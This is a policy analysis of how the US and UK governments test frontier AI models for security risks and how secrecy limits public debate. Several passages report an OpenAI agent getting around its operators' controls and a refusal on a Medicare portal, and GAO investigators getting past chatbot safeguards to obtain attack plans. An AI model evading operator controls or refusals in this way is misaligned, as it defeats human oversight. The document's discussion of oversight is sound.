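In section 3.3 of NSM-25, Biden made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for AI developers. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. The institute led the unclassified tests, and other agencies were to add classified ones. Companies could refuse any of these tests.

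| Subject | Who tests | Kind of test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, acting without supervision | AI Safety Institute | Unclassified | At least two unreleased models by 22 April 2025 |
| Offensive cyber skills | NSA's AI Security Center | Classified | Ability to test by 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Department of Energy | Classified and unclassified | First evaluation by 22 April 2025 |
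| Biological and chemical weapons, using secret information | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Classified | Plan for future tests by 22 May 2025 |

The Department of Energy was the obvious choice for nuclear tests because it owns the national laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and much of their knowledge is secret by law. A civilian tester who asked a model how to build a warhead could not tell whether the answer was right. Biden wanted the department to test a model both as it arrived and after extra training that might bring out hidden skills, and to finish within 30 days of receiving it. He also asked for safeguards so that nobody would mistake the government's secret biological and chemical tests of models for weapons research.

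Any agency that ran or paid for safety tests had to send the results to the institute within 30 days of finishing, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If an agency concluded that people could use a model to cause significant harm to the public, the institute would tell the developer and recommend what to do. At least once a year, the institute and the Department of Energy each had to report to the President, through the national security adviser, on their findings and whether the test methods were good enough. The first reports were due on 21 July 2025, and no public version of either is known.

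This gave the government one place to bring test results together, but it gave intelligence analysts no part in interpreting them. In that section of the memorandum, Biden mentioned ODNI only as one of the agencies that should prioritize research on AI safety and security.

In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. It included members from the Pentagon (including the NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Biologists, weapons scientists and code-breakers could plan tests together, though Biden's memorandum left each agency in charge of its own tests.

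### From safety institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He presented this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", but the centre kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks much as before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments.

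That month the Commerce Department's AI center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the agreements allow tests before and after release.

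Companies also give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards (The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*). Tests with the safeguards on show roughly what an ordinary customer could get a model to do. Turning them off gives a better idea of what a foreign state could do with stolen weights, since a thief can retrain a model to stop refusing.

CAISI's position then weakened quickly. The White House hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, left a few months later. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) says that Fall resigned, but Representative Ro Khanna (2026), in a letter to the Commerce Department, cited public reports that the White House had forced out both men. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out Trump's new order,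 according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre still had no permanent director in November. By then it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

When Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, the yearly reports and the 30-day rule on sharing results lost their legal basis. CAISI could keep its agreements with companies because Commerce had signed them itself.

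### What Executive Order 14409 changed

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), three days earlier, on 2 June. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he was responding to new models, particularly Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that were far faster than people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials had until 1 August to do two main things.

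They had to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber skills and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners with the government's help. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because these partners get the model first.

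An earlier draft allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying new models. He added that the framework should cover only models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber skills, not every new version.

The Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security lead this work, and they must consult NIST, CAISI's parent body. But under the order, "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", after consulting several other listed officials, who do not include NIST. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, stresses that it is unusual to give this decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body.

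The literal wording of that sentence covers only the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it to mean that the director also decides which models are over the threshold. Most commentators understand it the same way, and it probably works that way in practice, in which case the same official sets the threshold and applies it.

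The order is much narrower than Biden's design. DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026) points out that the order covers only cybersecurity, though officials could later create something similar for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The order also does not call for tests of whether a model acts on its own in harmful ways, which Biden had requested and which bear directly on the control question. Its section on frontier models does not name the DNI, set a deadline for sharing results or require a yearly report. The NSA must share its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

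### How officials have carried it out

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that officials would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The framework was still secret five weeks later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained secret in mid-October, when Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models it covers.

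The NSA has taken a key role in the testing programme, and by late August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). He did not say which companies were taking part. Access to all models goes well beyond the occasional leap in ability that Sacks had described, which suggests that even people close to the White House had different ideas of what companies were volunteering for.

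CAISI kept some work outside the secret benchmark. It worked with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the NSA's AI Security Center, which, like CAISI, has since been renamed, to write ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming containment before the agents resume work, and notifying the government. OpenAI's agent got around its operators' controls on the Australian Medicare portal. A company that followed the guidance would presumably have reported this sooner, but companies are not required to follow it.

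CAISI also worked with Scale AI, a company that prepares data and tests for AI developers, on a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. It has 600 questions whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67 percent. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered anyway (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

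Testing an agent's behaviour is harder than checking its answers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. If an agent like the one on the Medicare portal had returned accurate spending figures, a tester who checked only the figures would have passed it. The tester would have had to read the record of its steps to see that it had evaded a refusal. There is still no standard way to test how safely agents act.

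### Who can stop a release?

Under Biden's memorandum, nobody in the testing system could stop a release. Trump's order also rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have required either without a statute authorizing it.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department nevertheless applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, described this as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The decision seems to have followed a report from Amazon that someone had got around the model's safeguards, and did not rest on formal tests or agreed thresholds (Transformer's *Washington made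 a frontier AI model disappear*).

Commerce therefore acted against a model for reasons that apparently did not come from its own testing centre. The legal basis for the action is also doubtful. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the Biden administration had planned an export category covering model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025.

Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing in all but name, although it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner wrote both this analysis and the October list of open questions, so they count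 as one critic's view. Still, it is hard to describe these events as purely voluntary.

### Britain's civilian institute

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. When ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025, they said it would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. AISI also formed a team with the Home Office to study how criminals misuse AI. It cannot stop a release, and it tests unreleased models only when companies agree.

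Britain separates testing from judgement. The institute tests models, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation can use the results when it writes assessments. Little is public about how often the two share results, and the Medicare case showed that officials can easily forget to tell a testing body.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to the Associated Press. UK AISI also kept publishing results after CAISI stopped. In a joint test of Kimi K3, which Khanna quotes, the two bodies found that the model's safeguards do "not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations".

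The British arrangement depends on American companies, because they build most of the leading models. Conner lists as an open question whether Trump's framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to the models it most needs to test.

### One model, two arrangements

Suppose an American company has trained a hypothetical model called Heron that can find and exploit flaws in common software without help. The company plans to give the model to its first business partners on 1 March and is willing to give it to the government 30 days earlier, on 30 January.

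| Step | Biden's design (2024) | Trump's design (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The AI Safety Institute runs unclassified tests and the NSA runs classified ones | The government uses a secret benchmark; CAISI may run its own tests under a separate agreement |
| Who is told? | The developer, the national security adviser and other agencies; later the President, in a yearly report | The developer, "as appropriate"; the order names no other recipient inside the government |
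| Who judges the threat? | Any agency may find that Heron could seriously harm the public; nobody must estimate whether someone will use it that way | The NSA director decides whether Heron's skills are above the threshold; nobody must estimate whether someone will misuse it |
| Who can act? | The company, on the institute's advice | Formally the company; in practice the White House or the Commerce Department may intervene |

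A weakness of the 2024 design was that the NSA could meet its deadline and still send test results to the institute after a model's release. If it finished its tests on 10 February, it had 30 days to send the results, until 12 March, which was 11 days after Heron's first release. Biden told the institute to discuss risks with developers before release, but that instruction covered the institute's own tests. A sensible NSA official would have phoned earlier, but the written rule didn't require it.

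In 2026 the decision could come faster because a single official makes it. The company may also learn less, since the benchmark is secret and officials could therefore tell it that Heron is above the threshold without explaining which skill put it there. An anonymous commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* says that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so the engineers who could fix a problem might be unable to read about it.

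Now suppose the NSA has also intercepted messages in which a foreign hacking group discusses using a model like Heron against American water companies. The chance that the group carries out a successful attack within a year is the chance that it gets hold of Heron, times the chance that it then tries an attack, times the chance that the attack works.

Tests help mainly with the last of these. Suppose the testers think an attack would succeed 60 percent of the time. If analysts put the chance that the group gets access at 50 percent and the chance that it then attempts an attack at 40 percent, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 12 percent. The intercepted messages might raise the chance of an attempt to 90 percent, and the overall chance to 27 percent. If the company's security team then showed that the group had only a 10 percent chance of getting access, the overall chance would fall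 to about 5 percent.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a test score is a poor measure of risk on its own. An official who saw only the 60 percent would be far too worried, and one who saw only the messages would not know whether the group could succeed. The testers, the NSA's analysts and the company's security team each hold one of the numbers, and neither president told anyone to multiply them. The NSA could come closest to doing so in 2026 because it has both the cyber tests and the intercepts, but in his order Trump asked it for a threshold, not a risk estimate.

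### Four ways to divide the work

Governments could organise this work in four main ways. A technical body such as CAISI or UK AISI could test models while intelligence analysts judge who would misuse them. An intelligence agency could lead, much as the NSA now does for cyber risk. Testers and analysts could work in a joint centre, like the one the Federation of American Scientists has proposed, modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center. Finally, an independent panel could check the government's work.

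| Arrangement | Skill | Trust from companies | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical body tests, analysts judge intent | Broad if well funded; needs help with secret subjects | Highest | Good, if there is a deadline for sharing results | Strong, because it can publish most tests |
| Intelligence agency leads | Excellent on cyberattacks, thinner elsewhere | Mixed | Fast | Weak, because it does most of the work in secret |
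| Joint centre | Potentially the best | Depends on which agency runs it | Slow to set up, then fast | Unclear unless one official is responsible |
| Independent panel | Good if members have clearances | Fairly high | Slowest if it checks every model | Strong if it reports to Congress |

The NSA's skills give it a good claim to the cyber tests, because it breaks into foreign networks and knows which attacks work against real defences. That experience would not help it judge a model's answers on viruses or nerve agents, and a model's cyber skill is only part of what makes it dangerous. CAISI covers more subjects, but it has a small budget and no permanent director, and it has lost several experts.

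Trust matters because companies can still decline to take part, at least formally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own plan for federal rules, published the day the order was signed, asks for a stronger CAISI as the government's leading institution on the subject. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) describes CAISI's experts as a trusted resource for American AI companies. OpenAI's preference is weak evidence of what is best for the public, since a company may like a small testing body with no power over it.

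Companies have a more specific reason to be wary of the NSA, which defends American networks and also exploits flaws in foreign ones. A developer that lends it a model like Heron may be lending it a weapon. The order calls for limits on how the government may use models it receives, but outsiders cannot check those limits while the framework is secret. Secret benchmarks are also a problem for public debate.

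Moving the tests to a civilian department would not remove the fear of political punishment. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's say over trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in dispute with the administration (Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). A few days later, the civilian Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. Clear published rules and a right to go to court would protect companies better than moving the tests.

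A technical body need not be **slow**. In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, backed a proposal for companies to share with CAISI any model that has new kinds of ability, a few weeks before release. The proposal would need no new law. Delay is more likely when testers pass their results to analysts, and a shorter deadline could fix that. A seven-day deadline would have got the NSA's findings on Heron to the institute by 17 February.

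A joint centre would remove that handover, but agencies can sometimes reach a common view without one. On 2 December 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement about models that had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. The agencies had assessed the problem with the companies involved and concluded there was no "immediate and widespread" threat (The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026)).

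This is probably the closest the government has come to a public judgement of risk based on what new models can do, and it is useful, since banks and hospitals need to know how quickly to upgrade. But it is incomplete by the standards of an intelligence assessment, because the agencies gave no likelihood or level of confidence and did not say which systems were affected. Their statement would be consistent with a narrow threat, or with one that arrives next year. The companies also helped to judge the danger from their own products. A joint centre might have the same faults, and its agencies could also blame each other for mistakes.

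The NSA's leadership is weakest on accountability. To address this, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The plan would take extra time, which matters when the government has a model for 30 days at most.

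It would also make the assessors less independent than they sound. The research centres named in the proposal already work for the agencies building the benchmark, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which would choose the assessors. They could catch technical errors, but they might hesitate to tell a major customer that its threshold was wrong.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the executive branch for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and its investigators got past the safeguards to obtain detailed, viable plans for terrorist attacks (Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). These investigators work for neither the President nor the companies. However, they tested models that were already public, so an audit of this kind can expose a failure only after the model's release.

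The best division would keep broad testing in civilian hands and give intelligence agencies the work that requires secret information. CAISI would be the companies' contact and run most tests, including tests of whether AI agents stay within their authorization. The NSA would run the classified cyber tests and the Energy laboratories the nuclear ones, and both would send their results to CAISI within a week. The NIC would then combine the results with intelligence on foreign hackers and thieves and state how likely serious misuse is. An outside panel could check the benchmarks once a year without delaying individual models, and the GAO could report to Congress on whether the arrangement works.

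The argument for keeping the NSA in the lead is that CAISI cannot yet do its part. With $10 million a year and no permanent head, it would struggle to test every major model in several fields within 30 days. The NSA is better at testing cyber skills today. But its secret benchmark does not measure whether a model stays under control, and CAISI would need a larger staff to test that for every major release. Matching Britain's spending would cost about $70 million more a year.

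## What does classification do to public debate about AI risk?

The NSA's benchmark is secret because Trump ordered a classified testing process, so outsiders cannot judge whether its threshold is sensible. An intelligence estimate of AI risk would probably be mostly secret too, and voters, researchers and companies could debate only the parts officials released. AI companies also keep much of what they know as trade secrets, so someone trying to find out how dangerous a model is may face both government and corporate secrecy.

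### What officials may classify

President Barack Obama set the current classification rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). They were still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), by the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees government secrecy.

An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

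- The official has the authority to classify.
- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- It falls into one of eight categories, such as intelligence sources, weapons of mass destruction, or scientific and economic matters related to national security.
- The official expects its release to damage national security and can identify or describe the damage.

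The expected damage decides the level: "Confidential" for damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage.

If government testers found that a model could break into a type of controller that runs water pumps, an official could easily describe the damage from publishing this, because hackers would learn what to attack and which model to use. A paper on how models learn arithmetic is basic research, which officials are not allowed to classify unless it clearly relates to national security. Much of the evidence on the control question falls between these two cases. For example, an OpenAI agent got around a refusal on the Medicare portal. Once the portal was secure, an official who wanted to classify the record of that incident might struggle to say what harm its release would do.

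Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if combining them reveals something new that meets the same test. An analyst could therefore turn public test scores, trade records and satellite images into a secret estimate of when Chinese developers will run short of chips.

Obama barred officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. If they have significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified, they must leave it unclassified. But the first person to apply these rules is the official who wants the information kept secret, and appeals are slow. ISOO counts more than 1,200 cases waiting before the final appeals panel, over half of which are there because an agency missed a deadline. Information normally stays classified for 10 years and can stay classified for 25, by which time an assessment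 of this year's models would be mainly of historical interest.

A stricter rule applies to nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing them or producing the material for them is secret from the moment anyone creates it until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". As written, the rule covers even people who have never seen a government document. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. A chatbot that worked out a bomb design from public physics might be producing born-secret information.

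No such law covers AI in general. If Anthropic discovers in its own tests that a model has a dangerous skill, the finding is not classified, because the government does not own or control it. Once the company gives the government a copy, officials may be able to classify what their own analysts write about it.

### Company secrets

Under US law, a company's information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Training methods would usually qualify, and an unreleased model's test scores might too.

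| Kind of secret | Who decides | Test | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | An authorized official | Describable damage to national security | Usually 10 years, up to 25; longer for some sources and weapon designs |
| Nuclear "born secret" information | Nobody, because the law applies automatically | Concerns nuclear weapons or material | Until the government declassifies it |
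| Trade secret | The company, subject to the courts | Economic value from secrecy, and reasonable protection | As long as the company keeps it secret |

A company can withhold a report because it is embarrassing, unless a law or contract requires it to publish, but an official may not classify one for that reason. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, does not cover a company's own files. It also lets agencies withhold confidential business information that companies have given them. In 2019 the Supreme Court made this easier by ruling that officials need not show that release would cause a company substantial competitive harm.

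Employment contracts add to the secrecy. In May 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements not to criticise it, after Vox reported that people who refused to sign them could lose their shares in the company. Outside testers also depend on the companies, which can limit their access or stop using them, according to the Associated Press.

### Who can see the evidence and check it?

The President, cleared officials and the congressional intelligence committees could read a secret estimate on AI. Allied officials might read parts of it under the sharing strategy that Trump ordered in NSPM-11, so a British official could know more about American intelligence on Chinese AI than most researchers in California.

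Officials can keep evidence from the public without classifying it, as they did when they stopped CAISI's public reports in June 2026. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction, and CAISI kept testing models internally, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed a web page about its testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft. Reuters could not establish why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). The Journal's sources later said the White House had ordered the removal.

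Readers could still learn about some weaknesses from UK AISI's work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies left out.

Even a published score is hard to interpret if the method is secret. Suppose officials announce that a model completed 70 percent of their hacking tasks. If there were 20 tasks, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent, from chance alone. With 200 tasks, the range would be about 63 to 76 percent. Readers would also need to know whether the tasks resembled real attacks, how many attempts the model had, and whether its safeguards were on. Officials could publish all of this without releasing the tasks themselves.

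It is unclear why the pre-release framework should be secret at all. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the text and the legal basis in August 2026, and then sued. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the group argues that Trump ordered secrecy only for the benchmarking method. The group has an interest in the case, but anyone can check this argument. In the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), "classified" describes the benchmarking process and does not appear in the paragraph on the voluntary framework.

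Officials may withhold a record on security grounds only if it is properly classified, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Exemption 1*. They could still cite another exemption, such as the one for business information. In September the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy about documents on an AI testing framework, but in November it declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

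### Who can answer in public?

Protect Democracy's lawyers named groups that needed the framework to make decisions. California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal rules, investors were committing money, and independent testers were studying the same models. These groups could comment on the framework, but officials could easily reply that the commenters did not know what was in it.

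Companies have more information but sometimes very little time to respond. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, it gave the company 90 minutes to comply. By the time the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, some "trusted partners" had regained access to Mythos 5, but nobody had published their names or how officials chose them.

People with security clearances can see the evidence, but the government must usually review what they write about it before they publish. A cleared scientist who thought an estimate exaggerated the danger could complain inside the government or to the intelligence committees, but could say little more in public than that the estimate was wrong. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that such consequential decisions about AI should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye".

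### Iraq in 2002 and Ukraine in 2022

Officials who hold a classified assessment can choose which parts to make public. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons shows the danger. Days after the agencies finished the secret version, the CIA published a shorter one as a white paper. Analysts had written "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction" programmes in the secret version, and the white paper's editors removed "We judge that". They wrote that "some" specialists doubted that the aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, without saying that these included the Energy Department, which knew most about enrichment. They left out the Air Force's dissent from the view that Iraq meant its drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons.

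Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had read the secret version but could not describe it to voters. He pressed the CIA to release more, and it published a judgement that Iraq seemed, for now, to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States. Congress authorised the war a few days later. In 2004 the Senate committee concluded that removing the caveats from the public version had misrepresented the analysts' judgements.

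Publishing the secret version would not have corrected every error, because its main judgements were also wrong. Members of Congress could have asked to read it, but The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past its summary.

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the American and British governments released intelligence about Russian troop plans, a plot to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv, and a plan to film a fake attack as an excuse for war. Officials published their conclusions but little of the evidence. When Matt Lee, an Associated Press reporter, asked the State Department for proof of the plan to film an attack, its spokesman offered only his own statement.

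The invasion on 24 February showed that the central warning was right. The disclosures did not prevent the war, but they probably made Russia's excuses less convincing and helped allies agree on sanctions. French intelligence had doubted that Vladimir Putin would invade, so allies with access to secrets had disagreed too. American officials then wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. Their sources had revealed Putin's secret plan but could not reveal how well Ukraine would fight.

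The public could judge the warnings about Ukraine within weeks, and readers could check an answer to the matching question after a year. A warning on the control question would be much harder to judge. If officials warned that a model might escape control and nothing happened, the warning might have been wrong, or the company might have acted on it. Readers would need to see the evidence to tell which.

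### What secrecy protects

Publishing test results can help attackers. A poisoner could use a chemistry benchmark's questions and a model's best answers as a manual, and a thief could use a ranking of models by hacking skill to choose which one to steal. Secrecy also keeps a test useful, since a developer that obtains the questions can train a model to pass it. The case for secrecy is strongest for the questions and the dangerous answers, and weaker for the number of questions or the scoring method.

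Companies also share more when the government promises to protect what they hand over. Trump's order provides for confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure rules when companies give the government early access to models. In July 2026 the administration started GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies use AI to find and fix software flaws. It relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from some lawsuits and keeps what they share confidential. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. According to Protect Democracy's filing, a senior official said the project would be "fundamentally challenged" without an extension.

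The White House task force may need similar promises for the warning system that Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, will build. Companies are to report breaches and jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A company would hesitate to report a jailbreak within hours if its competitors could read the details the next day.

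The case for protecting human sources is even stronger, because exposure can get them killed. A Chinese engineer who describes an unreleased model may be one of only five people who know about it, so even a vague sentence in a public estimate could identify the engineer.

Most of these reasons weaken with time, but at different speeds. A source may need protection for life, but the government could publish many test findings on AI models after a short delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A similar delay could work for many AI findings because a company can usually repair the safeguards of a model that runs on its own computers. It cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so publishing a weakness in one might help attackers for years.

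### Ways to publish more

ODNI could publish an estimate's key judgements and keep the rest secret, as it did with the 2007 estimate on Iran. But many readers concluded from the first sentence of that estimate that the danger had passed. The analysts had written for officials who knew that Iran was still enriching uranium in the open, and a footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" did not include this declared work. Two months later, the DNI, Mike McConnell, told senators that he would have presented the estimate differently. Analysts who expect to publish should therefore write the public version for readers who lack officials' background knowledge, and have the dissenting agencies check it.

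Officials can put the secret parts of a document in a classified annex. Under Obama's rules, they should do this whenever practicable if only a small part of the document is secret. But the public cannot tell how important the annex is, which is already a problem with Biden's and Trump's AI memoranda. Officials should at least state in the main text which subjects the annex covers and whether it would change the published conclusions.

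Outsiders with security clearances can check secret work and report on it. In 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, reviewed intelligence on missile threats. Its public summary contradicted the agencies, warning that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States with missiles within about five years of deciding to. North Korea tested a long-range rocket weeks later, which made the commission look prescient, but the country did not test a missile able to reach the United States until 2017. Outsiders can be wrong too, and the public has to take their summary on trust, as it does the official one. For AI, most of the best reviewers work for AI companies or hold foreign passports.

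Congress can set a deadline for publication. In December 2019 it gave the DNI 30 days to publish an unclassified report naming those responsible for the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. ODNI released one in February 2021, more than a year late and after a new president had taken office. In March 2023 Congress gave the DNI 90 days to declassify information on possible links between the Wuhan Institute of Virology and COVID-19. ODNI published a ten-page report five days late, and Senator Josh Hawley, who had sponsored the law, complained that it had withheld too much. A deadline helps because lawmakers can complain once it passes, but it works best when they also list the questions the report must answer.

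Officials could also publish their test methods while keeping dangerous results secret. UK AISI made its testing software, Inspect, public in 2024, so outsiders can find flaws in the tool without seeing what the institute learned about a particular model. Trump left room for something similar in NSPM-11, which told the DNI and the Pentagon to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security for review before publication "where appropriate". Releasing these methods would help scientists, but officials would have to publish at least a general conclusion for a hospital to know whether to worry about a new model.

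### Publishing the mock judgement

ODNI could publish most of the invented key judgement in the first section, that a Chinese developer was unlikely to match the best US models within 12 months.

| Part of the judgement | Could ODNI publish it? | What readers would lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" within 12 months, on a broad range of independent tests | Yes | The finding, and a way to check it a year later |
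| Moderate confidence, with little reporting on unreleased models | The level, yes; the reason might reassure Chinese firms that their secrecy works | The warning that analysts know mainly about released models |
| Assumption that access to chips will not change greatly | Yes, without the secret chip count | The easiest point for critics to challenge |
| More chips or a theft would make a match more likely | Yes | A way to tell when the judgement is out of date |
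| One agency sees a roughly even chance | Yes, if necessary without naming the agency | The fact that the agencies disagree |

An editor following the example of the Iraq white paper might reduce this assessment to "China will struggle to match American AI in the coming year." Politicians who opposed chip controls could quote that sentence to argue that the controls were unnecessary, and those who supported them could quote it as proof that they were working. The full version would make both arguments harder, because the analysts assumed that access to chips would stay much the same and did not say what would happen if the controls ended.

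ODNI would still have to time its public updates carefully. Suppose a spy reports that the developer lacks the chips for a larger training run. In the earlier calculation, that report cut the chance of a match from 25 to 10 percent, or from "unlikely" to "very unlikely". If ODNI changed the public wording the next day without a public reason, the developer might start looking for the spy. Publishing updates on a fixed schedule would make this less likely, but the public would sometimes have an older, less accurate judgement than officials did.

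ODNI could declassify its own chip estimate, but it might not be able to publish the American half of the comparison on its own. If the analysts counted unreleased models among the best American ones, the scores would belong to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and ODNI would normally need their consent to publish them.

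## Does treating AI risk as an intelligence matter feed an arms race?

If ODNI published an estimate that a Chinese developer was close to matching the best US models, American and Chinese officials might both press their own companies to go faster. Both governments could then neglect dangers they share, such as losing control of a powerful model. People who worry about this often draw on a theory of what happens when governments call something a security threat.

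### What securitization means

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, usually an official, securitizes an issue by persuading an audience that it threatens the survival of something they value, such as their state, and that this justifies measures ordinary politics would not allow. For example, a health minister securitizes a new virus by saying it could kill millions and persuading parliament to let the police close shops. If parliament refuses, the minister has only made a "securitizing move".

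Securitization theory applies whether or not the threat is real. Governments can securitize an imaginary danger or leave a serious one to ordinary politics. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde usually preferred ordinary politics, in which people can argue about trade-offs and change their minds, but they accepted that a state under attack may have no choice but to securitize.

### How well does the theory fit AI?

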